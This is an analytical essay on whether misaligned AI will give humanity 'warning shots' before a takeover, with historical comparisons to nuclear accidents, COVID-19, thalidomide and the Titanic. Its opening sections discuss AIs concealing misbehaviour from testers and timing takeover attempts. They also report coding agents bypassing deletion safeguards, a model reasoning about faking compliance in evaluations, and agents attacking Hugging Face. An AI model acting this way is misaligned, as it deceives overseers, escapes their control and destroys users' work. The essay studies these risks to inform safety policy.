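The simplest argument for expecting a warning is that progress is gradual. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a version of it from the researcher Ben Garfinkel in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Garfinkel thought that if AIs tended to develop harmful goals, people should notice well before the results were catastrophic. He hoped people would then stop building systems that kept failing in the same horrible way.

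AIs are also much better at some things than others. An AI might be a superb hacker but a poor judge of what a security team will notice, so it could attempt something serious and fail. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if an AI that is good enough to be frightening is also good at judging its own chances. But such an AI could easily misjudge them, especially in a situation unlike any in its training.

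Developers replace their models often, which gives a model less reason to wait until it can take over. If it expects developers to change its goals before then, a clumsy attempt now may be its best chance. But a model that expects to be able to pass its goals on to its successor might do that instead, without people noticing.

If many different AIs are in use, the first to attempt a takeover will tend to be one that has overestimated its chances. Suppose twenty AIs each have a 10% chance of success, but their own estimates vary widely, and each will act only if its estimate is above 50%. Any AI that acts has greatly overestimated its chances and has a 90% chance of failing. The argument is weaker for copies of a single model, since they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it.

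Some AIs may also not plan far enough ahead to wait. One participant in Kokotajlo's discussion imagined an AI that tries to take over the world without understanding that somebody can unplug its computer. He put the chance of a warning shot from this general kind of mistake at 2 to 10%. Another suggested an AI that cares only about the next hour, which would gain nothing by holding back for years. Kokotajlo doubted that an AI capable of so much damage would have such convenient limitations. But an AI could frighten people without threatening the world. For example, an agent that cuts corners to finish a task can do real harm even if it doesn't plan beyond that task.

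### Why the warnings may thin out

Carlsmith expects at least some warning shots if misalignment is a real problem. He uses the term for cases where people notice and correct an AI that seeks power in ways they didn't intend, while it is still fairly weak. These include experiments in which researchers try to provoke such behaviour. Weak systems are easier to correct, and they are worse at predicting when people will correct them. He would rather have warnings early, when the systems are easier to control and people have longer to study what went wrong.

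However, he expects fewer warnings as AIs become more capable, whether or not they become better aligned. A more capable AI can better predict what people are looking for and which attempts they would stop. Visible misbehaviour would then decline, and people might think they had fixed the problem, or that the earlier AIs had just been stupid. People in Bostrom's story make the same mistake about trucks and drones. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or might never happen, because an AI that understands why power would be useful may realize almost immediately why it should hide its attempts to gain it.

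Attention to a problem may also fail to solve it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, they may only teach it to avoid lies that they would detect. The penalties might even help it learn which lies those are. The commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (July 2026) similarly distinguishes using incidents to find an underlying problem from patching each one as it comes up. It describes developers as "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch.

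Even if everyone understood the danger, some developers might continue because they thought the risk was smaller than others did, or worth taking for the reward, and this would pressure more careful developers to keep up. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate than harm from climate change and easier to trace to its cause, which might produce a faster response.

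### How much time would there be?

The chance of a warning depends on how often alarming incidents happen and how long people have before it is too late. Suppose incidents occur at random, at an average rate of λ a month, during the T months between the first AI that could cause one and the first AI that nobody could stop. Then

P(at least one incident) = 1 − e^(−λT).

If warning shots happen at a rate of 0.1 a month, or one every ten months on average, the chance of at least one is about 45% over 6 months and 91% over 24. Concealment lowers the rate, and fast progress shortens the period. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate or how long the period will be.

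| Rate of visible incidents | Chance of at least one in 6 months | Chance of at least one in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a month | 45% | 91% |
| 0.05 a month, because AIs conceal half of them | 26% | 70% |
| 0.1 a month at first, halving every six months | 35% | 56% |

The last row is a simple version of Carlsmith's worry. If incidents become rarer that quickly, the chance of ever seeing one rises to only about 58%, even with unlimited time, so people who have had no warning after two years probably won't get one.

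A warning also has to come early enough for people to respond. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. If a law on AI took that long, only an incident in the first 7 months of a 24-month period would leave enough time. At the original rate of 0.1 incidents a month, the chance of an incident in those 7 months is about 50%, compared with about 91% for the full 24 months. In a 6-month period, no incident would come early enough. Companies can move faster than legislatures, and Carlsmith notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, take little time.

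The formula also assumes that we know the rate. If Hubinger is right that advanced AIs will be alike, they might either all misbehave openly or all hide it. Suppose these two cases are equally likely, with 0.2 visible incidents a month in the first and none in the second. The average rate is still 0.1, but the chance of a warning within 24 months drops from 91% to about 50%. More time can't raise it above 50%, because the second case never produces a visible incident.

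### The record of 2025 and 2026

People have already seen many cases of misbehaviour by AIs in use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counted 698 incidents in transcripts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number grew 4.9-fold. The study defines scheming as covert misalignment, but its count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may only resemble scheming or be an early form of it. In some incidents, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

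That is about 116 incidents a month, more than a thousand times the rate in the example above, so the result of any such calculation depends heavily on what counts as alarming. The count covers only incidents that users noticed and chose to post. It could also have risen simply because more people were using agents.

AIs have misbehaved in tests too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which a model reasoned explicitly about appearing to comply during evaluations to preserve its preferred behaviour. The scenario was contrived, but the experiment showed a model could at least reason this way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also being tested, with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

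All of this counts against the strongest form of the "no warning" view, on which AIs would look safe until they took over. It also fits badly with Bostrom's picture of behaviour that steadily improves as AIs become smarter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback their developers use to train them. But Bostrom's story included years of public accidents, so accidents alone don't refute it. Kokotajlo's argument was about events dramatic enough to convert half of all sceptics, and a few hundred stories about deleted files are not that dramatic.

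The record of 698 incidents contains only AIs that somebody caught, so it can't show whether a strategic AI would reveal itself. Any AIs already good at hiding would be missing from it. People who expect a treacherous turn and people who don't can both predict that clumsy AIs will misbehave in public, so seeing this happen should do little to resolve their disagreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, and concludes that it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

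The same uncertainty applies to the July attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter version of the AI would have tried to cover its tracks. The essay also reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The attack shows that agents will break rules to finish a task, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it were pursuing a goal over several years and understood that patience would help.

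If the number of incidents falls in future, people won't know whether AIs have become safer or better at hiding misbehaviour. Carlsmith argues that good results on tests for deception may reveal little, since a capable AI could recognise what the testers want. Developers would need to understand an AI's objectives well enough to check them another way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect misaligned AI before it was in control, and warns that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent.

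### People who have changed their minds

Some writers on AI safety now think early arguments were too quick to rule out warnings. They point out that models are replaced often, have uneven abilities, and have already misbehaved. After the July attack, one commentator joked that there would be so many warning shots that everyone would get tired of them.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal essay by someone who works at an AI safety organisation. The author had put the chance of disaster at 5 to 15% without quite believing it, and had scoffed at the idea that an AI under evaluation in a laboratory would decide to escape. The author now finds such dangers real and expects more warning shots of increasing severity. But the author used to count on society having five to ten years to react, and now takes seriously the possibility that it has only six months to two years.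 At the illustrative rate of 0.1 incidents a month, a warning would be almost certain within five years but slightly less likely than not within six months. The author fears that even if a warning succeeds, the resulting laws and coalitions could come far too late.

One of the investigators who examined the attack for the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. It could be the last even if many more incidents follow, because careless agents could keep deleting files and breaking into computers for years while the AIs that matter most learn what investigators look for.

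## What do nuclear accidents and crises show?

The best-known comparison between AI and a nuclear accident is a private remark that the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes to the head of a leading AI company. In February 2026 Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that this executive thought the prospects were so grim that, in Russell's words, "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. Russell repeated the story on a podcast that summer. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, by Gardels, quotes him as saying the executive feared that governments would otherwise stay out and that a bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. Russell has not named the executive, so nobody can confirm the remark. The reasoning behind it depends on nuclear disasters having made governments restrain nuclear technology, which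 we can check.

Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, describes the kind of event Russell had in mind, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity or freezes its financial system for weeks, killing mainly people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, expects something similar. In November 2025 he said that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment", according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). A year later he likened the attack on Hugging Face to the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes his prediction that AI's Chernobyl would come in 2026 or 2027.

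Other people in the field fear that one conspicuous tragedy could taint AI as a whole, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. In it, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge compares the risk to the Hindenburg disaster, which he says destroyed interest in airships.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation got out. The two million people living nearby received an average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and the accident killed nobody at the time.

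A near miss had already occurred in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators found the problem within about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it had not done so before the accident in Pennsylvania.

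Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 and blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and complacency more than faulty equipment. It recommended that a single administrator replace the five commissioners who ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power.

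In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the electricity companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They could copy the US Navy, which already ran its reactors under a strict system of training and inspection, and the institute's first head was a retired admiral from that programme. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, still inspect and grade each plant, and the companies' chief executives hear how their plants compare. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them.

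Order figures give little support to the common view that Three Mile Island ended the construction of reactors in the United States. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, and only 13 in the next four years combined, all before the accident in 1979. They later cancelled all 41 ordered from 1974 to 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth fell by more than half after the oil crisis of 1973. Construction costs and interest rates were also rising.

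Utilities had cancelled about 40 planned reactors before the accident, most of them in the previous five years. From 1980 to 1984 they cancelled about 50 more, and the rate rose from roughly eight a year to ten. They also finished many reactors already under construction, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990.

The accident still made some difference. New rules made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to build, and required emergency plans for the surrounding area. On Long Island, the county refused to help plan an evacuation, and the completed Shoreham plant closed in 1989 without ever selling power commercially. The accident can't have caused the fall in orders, which began five years earlier, but it may also help explain why orders did not recover once the economy improved.

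### What the 2022 essay draws from it

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* (2022), by the pseudonymous NickGabs, accepts that older trends explain much or all of the slowdown. Its case that the accident was a warning shot depends more on public opinion. Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were both at about 45 percent. Support recovered within a few months and then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

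The essay argues that an accident's size is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. Some earlier American reactor accidents had killed people but attracted much less notice than Three Mile Island. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had opened less than two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, and journalists often compared the two. There was also little other news that week, and the accident took up 40 percent of evening television news. A spokesman for the plant said there was no risk of a meltdown, but the NRC soon contradicted him. In one poll, 36 percent of respondents expected a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce.

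NickGabs concludes that people worried about AI should prepare detailed proposals, find political allies, make use of the public's distrust of large technology companies, and perhaps commission realistic fiction about an AI takeover. The history in the essay supports the first suggestion better than the last. A film and a lot of confusion helped to frighten the public, but the regulator remained weak even after Congress and the president had reformed it. It often failed to inspect plants, and its staff didn't always know what needed changing. The industry's own inspectors did better because they understood reactors. More fear would not have given the NRC that knowledge. (The author describes the essay as about 50 hours' work and as weak evidence, since it rests on one case.)

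### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within a few months. Russell put the death toll at about 4,000 and the financial cost at about a trillion dollars in today's money. That death toll matches a United Nations estimate of eventual deaths among the most exposed people, but some estimates for all of Europe are several times higher. The Soviet government did not admit to the accident until 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

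Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion, and both are still in force. One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident whose radiation could seriously affect them, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, could act so fast partly because it had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union was already a member, and under Mikhail Gorbachev it wanted to show that it had become more open.

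They were also easy for governments to accept, since neither required any country to close a reactor or make one safer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their plants, was not adopted until June 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments were worried about the ageing reactors it had left behind, so Chernobyl was not the only cause. Even this convention has no penalties. Countries report on their own plants and answer questions from other members.

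Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. But Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors were running again before the end of 1987, and the last ran until December 2000. This is a discouraging precedent for an executive who expects a disaster on that scale to make governments take control. One reader of Gilman's essay asked why anyone would expect governments to be ready after a disaster if they have not practised beforehand. The IAEA's 29 years of practice did a lot to speed up the two conventions, and AI has no equivalent body.

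### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation. Evacuating more than 150,000 people did much more harm. Local authorities have linked about 2,300 deaths, many among elderly people, to the hardships of evacuation and displacement.

Three days later, the German government announced that it would suspend its plans to keep reactors running longer, and it soon took the oldest ones offline. On 30 June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during a gas shortage.

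Germany could decide so quickly to phase out nuclear power because it had already passed a law to do so in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the tsunami, so the decision after Fukushima mostly restored the earlier policy. Merkel's party also faced an election in late March in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost six decades, and lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

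France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors after the Fukushima accident. Britain went ahead with plans for new ones, and China paused approvals of new reactors until 2012. Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors for checks but began restarting them in 2015, while Germany, where the accident had hurt nobody, gave up nuclear power.

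*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports a similar pattern after Chernobyl, when the strength of public reactions in Europe was unrelated to how badly the fallout had affected each country. It attributes national differences partly to political allies. Opponents of nuclear power in Germany had the support of the Green Party, while those in France had no party behind them and failed to stop construction, although public opinion on nuclear power was similar in the two countries. The essay also counts Finland among the opponents' successes, but the Finnish parliament approved a new reactor in 2002.

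International action was weaker after Fukushima than after Chernobyl. The IAEA gave both accidents its highest severity rating, but after Fukushima its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. An experienced institution is evidently not enough to produce a strong response when governments see little need for a new treaty.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

In September 2026, Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat* compared warnings about AI to those of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. The reporter said people had not fully faced the danger of the bomb until somebody used it, and asked whether AI needed such a moment too. "Probably," said Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at a Denver university.

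The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year and made the danger of nuclear weapons clear. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onward, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

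The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards. The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. It failed mainly because neither side trusted the other to keep its promises. Lack of preparation was not the reason, since American officials and scientists had worked out most of the proposal by March 1946.

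Hiroshima had also shown how useful the bomb was, and Joseph Stalin responded by speeding up Soviet work on one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, he set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. Stalin had already started a smaller project during the war, so he would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, though perhaps less urgently.

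### How much did the Cuban missile crisis cause?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for 13 days. Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. On the same day, American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

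The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both agreements came within ten months of the crisis and are still in force.

The case that the crisis caused a change in policy is strongest for the hotline. Some messages between the leaders had taken many hours to send, decode and translate, and Moscow broadcast its final offer over the radio to save time. At disarmament talks earlier in 1962, the Americans had suggested better communications. After the crisis, both governments knew why they needed them, and a telegraph line was cheap.

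The crisis's effect on the test ban is harder to judge. Negotiations had been going on since 1958, and the public had worried about fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States and Britain offered a very similar partial ban in August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis, and the Soviet Union refused it. The Soviet Union changed its mind within a year, which suggests that the crisis helped. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was also falling out with China, and both superpowers had just completed large series of tests. The partial ban also avoided the old dispute about inspections, because each side could detect tests above ground from a distance. The crisis probably brought forward an agreement that was already close.

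The treaty didn't end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly warned an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew for another two decades.

| Event | Immediate harm | What was ready | Main response and delay |
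|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | At least 70,000 deaths | No agreed plan | Baruch Plan after 10 months, which failed |
| Cuban missile crisis | Few deaths, but a near miss for nuclear war | A draft partial test ban and a proposal for better communications | Hotline after 8 months, test ban after 9 |
| Three Mile Island | No deaths | The Navy's methods of training and inspection | The industry's inspection body after 9 months |
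| Chernobyl | About 30 deaths within months, with thousands of later deaths predicted | Voluntary guidelines from the IAEA | Two conventions after 5 months, a safety convention after 8 years |
| Fukushima, as seen from Germany | None in Germany | The phase-out law of 2002 | Vote to close all reactors after less than 4 months |

In these five cases, more deaths did not bring a faster or stronger response. The successful responses all built on something already drafted or tried, and most demanded little from those who agreed to them. The exception was Germany, which gave up nuclear power after decades of arguing about it. These cases are famous, and a list of less famous near misses like Davis-Besse would probably contain many more failures.

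### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, and a disaster at one of them could bring strict rules for all, so they have the same reason to inspect one another that the American utilities had. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. But AI companies compete for the same customers, while each utility usually had its own territory and could share safety lessons without losing customers to the others. Regulators also often let utilities pass the costs on to customers. A model that anyone can download is also harder to inspect than a reactor, because thousands of people can run copies that no inspector will ever visit.

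Radioactive fallout also made Chernobyl impossible to hide. Swedish instruments could detect it from more than a thousand kilometres away, and it could be identified as coming from a reactor. An AI that escapes from its developer's computers leaves mostly digital records, and the developer may hold most of them. Landymore describes Hinton expecting a blackout. Everyone would notice it, but AI's role might not be visible, as Leicht warned.

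Engineers understood reactors well enough to learn from accidents. Investigators at Three Mile Island could find the valve that failed and work out what each operator had done, and Soviet engineers could change the control rods in other reactors of the Chernobyl type. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that detailed investigations of every crash have similarly helped to keep fatal aviation accidents below one per twenty million flight hours, but that AI developers lack this kind of understanding. AI also changes faster than reactors did, so a rule may be out of date within a year, while a reactor rule written in 1980 still made sense in 1990.

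The notification convention is probably the easiest part of this history to apply to AI. A company can warn others that an agent broke out of its test environment without understanding why it did. A treaty that makes AI safer would be much harder to write, as a treaty on reactor safety was.

### Did caution cost lives?

Reactors replace other sources of electricity, including coal, which kills people every day through air pollution even without accidents. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. If so, more people probably died each time fear of accidents kept a reactor from being built and a coal plant ran instead.

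Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. At that rate, the closures would have killed more people in four years than the 4,000 that Russell attributes to Chernobyl. In Japan, electricity prices rose after the reactors shut down, and people used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, far more than radiation from the accident had killed.

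All of these figures come from models of what would have happened otherwise, so they are much less certain than a count of recorded deaths. They also depend on what replaced nuclear power. A country that closed its coal plants first could have given up reactors with far fewer deaths. Three Mile Island was only a small part of the reason that American reactors went unbuilt, because utilities had stopped ordering them years before the accident.

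For AI, the equivalent harm would be medicines that arrive late or accidents that better software would have prevented. That harm could be large, and a frightened legislature might ignore it because nobody can name the people who would have lived. But a pause in training more capable models would not force anyone to switch to something as deadly as coal, since people could keep using existing models. Countries could also still reconsider their energy policies after Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history. If the people who fear AI most are right, an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to change course, and that risk would justify accepting much more harm from caution than the risks of nuclear power ever did. Restrictions after a major AI accident could repeat Germany's mistake if those fears are wrong.

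## What do other disasters and shocks show?

People who doubt that warning shots work mainly cite COVID-19, which killed far more people than every nuclear accident combined. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* puts the damage at 20 million or more deaths and over $10 trillion. Nate Soares treated the aftermath as a practice run for AI and reported in 2022 that campaigners had achieved almost nothing. By 2026, governments had done more, though much of that work was unfinished.

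### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Kokotajlo expected that if it killed millions, most people would see how badly governments had prepared and would support spending more. Millions died, and spending rose for a while. But by May 2026 international aid for health had fallen back to its 2009 level, according to a monitoring board that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up in 2018. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* describes the board's report, which also found that vaccines for mpox, a relative of smallpox, took 24 to 27 months to reach poorer countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

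The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, argues that the pandemic was a warning shot because it made a global catastrophe much easier to imagine. Specialists had expected governments to panic, overspend and then lose interest, so they planned how to protect the money from later cuts. But Ord writes that "we didn't even see a panic stage" in spending on defences against future pandemics. This spending was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States, where a $30 billion preparedness proposal dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill. Ord's account may be too bleak for the world as a whole, since The Brussels Times' *World still remains ill-prepared for pandemic, experts warn* reports that recent pandemics led to reforms and billions of dollars of investment, though the monitoring board thought this insufficient.

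Countries adopted the WHO pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency. They reached agreement only by postponing the hardest question, which is what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous new virus. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains the dispute. Poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines and want a guarantee that they will get the drugs and vaccines developed from the samples they share. Richer countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO. But they don't want scientists to have to sign contracts before using the data, because they fear this would slow research when speed matters most.

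A possible compromise would let anyone use the data but require a company to sign a contract before it sells a product. Critics reply that by then the company could refuse to sign. The United States has left the WHO, takes no part in the talks, and is making its own deals to exchange health aid for virus data. Countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until they settle the question. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), in November 2026 they were still promising to settle it by May 2027.

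Soares's own test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the US government published a policy that ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research from mid-November. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and notes that most of its seven banned categories were already in an expert report from 2004. The banned work includes experiments that turn bird flu into a human disease and attempts to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. So officials had a usable list of dangerous experiments for 22 years, including six years after COVID-19 appeared.

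The policy does not yet cover private funding. According to the policy text quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2026), stopping all such research would require further legislation. Many microbiologists think the policy already goes too far. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the categories are so broad that they could obstruct work on future outbreaks, and would rather spend money on safer laboratories.

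This is much more than the "approximately nothing" of 2022, but far short of the global ban Soares had in mind. It also depended on who was in power. Donald Trump ordered the policy in May 2025, weeks after the White House published a web page blaming the pandemic on a Chinese laboratory. Investigators still disagree about that, and Ord describes credible inquiries as about evenly split. One person who replied to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* had warned that campaigners outside AI safety normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. The American policy fits that estimate, but a response that slow would come too late if AI leaves less time.

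Smaller incidents have sometimes led to faster action. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for similar experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, a few months after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, though nobody had died. It lifted the pause in 2017. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The country then changed its rules so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 it approved a COVID-19 test about two weeks after its first case.

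Others who replied to Soares listed threats that governments had handled well, including the Y2K computer bug and the risk of an asteroid strike, which they acted on without needing a disaster first. They thought the response depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether a remedy is available. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have, and that after COVID-19 they hadn't even matched their past successes. That is a good reason not to rely on governments alone, but a weaker reason to expect nothing from them, because South Korea shows that a country can learn a great deal from a small shock.

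### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and the manufacturer withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with shortened limbs or other damage. The United States largely avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Even so, the company that wanted to sell it had given it to about 20,000 Americans in loosely run trials.

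Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill since 1961 because he thought that companies charged too much. He wanted to weaken their patents and make them prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962, his opponents had stripped out much of the bill. On 15 July, after Kefauver's staff pointed a reporter to Kelsey, *The Washington Post* reported her refusal. Both chambers then passed a stronger bill with no votes against it, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

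The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective and tightened the rules for trials, but it dropped Kefauver's plans for patents. It didn't match the scandal well, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and the existing safety law had already kept it off the American market. Congress passed the part of Kefauver's bill that people could connect to deformed babies, but not the measures on prices that he had started with.

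The law gave the FDA much of its present power, which some people want to copy for AI. In May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a Senate committee that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed it widely. People who want such a review could draft it now and wait for a scandal, but they should expect to lose any part that the scandal doesn't help them explain. They should also expect an argument about the review's drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although the number had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too.

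### The Titanic

About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912. The ship carried about 2,200 people and had lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than the law required. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's size, using a table that dated from the 1890s. The table's top category covered every ship above 10,000 tons, and the Titanic measured over 46,000.

Shipping companies added lifeboats within weeks of the Titanic's sinking in April 1912. In July the US Congress required large passenger ships to keep a radio operator on duty day and night, because a nearby ship had missed the Titanic's distress calls while its only operator slept. In January 1914, 21 months after the sinking, a conference in London produced the first international convention on safety at sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and created a permanent patrol to watch for icebergs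 in the North Atlantic.

The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War began in August 1914 and it never came into force as planned. Some countries put parts of it into their own laws, and the ice patrol continued. Governments negotiated a replacement in 1929 that took effect in 1933, so a working treaty took 21 years, although people had understood the problem within a week. An AI treaty could be just as vulnerable to a war or a serious dispute between the United States and China, so there is a case for rules that each country can apply by itself until a treaty takes effect.

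Hasty regulation caused trouble too. In July 1915 the Eastland, a passenger steamer, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. It had always been unstable, and its owners had just added lifeboats and rafts to meet a new American law. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight for the disaster. Holly Elmore complains that AI campaigners comfort themselves with the saying that regulation is "written in blood". Safety rules at sea often did follow deaths, but such a rule can still be wrong for some of the ships it covers.

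### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into bacteria that can live in the human gut. A colleague was alarmed, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974, although nobody was known to have been harmed by such work, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments.

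About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and to match precautions to the estimated danger. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines had been in place for 50 years when NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes red tape from low-risk work.

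Grace uses this case to argue that people can act on a danger without waiting for an alarm. The case has also inspired people who work on AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre to agree on principles for their field. In March 2023 the institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, but no laboratory did.

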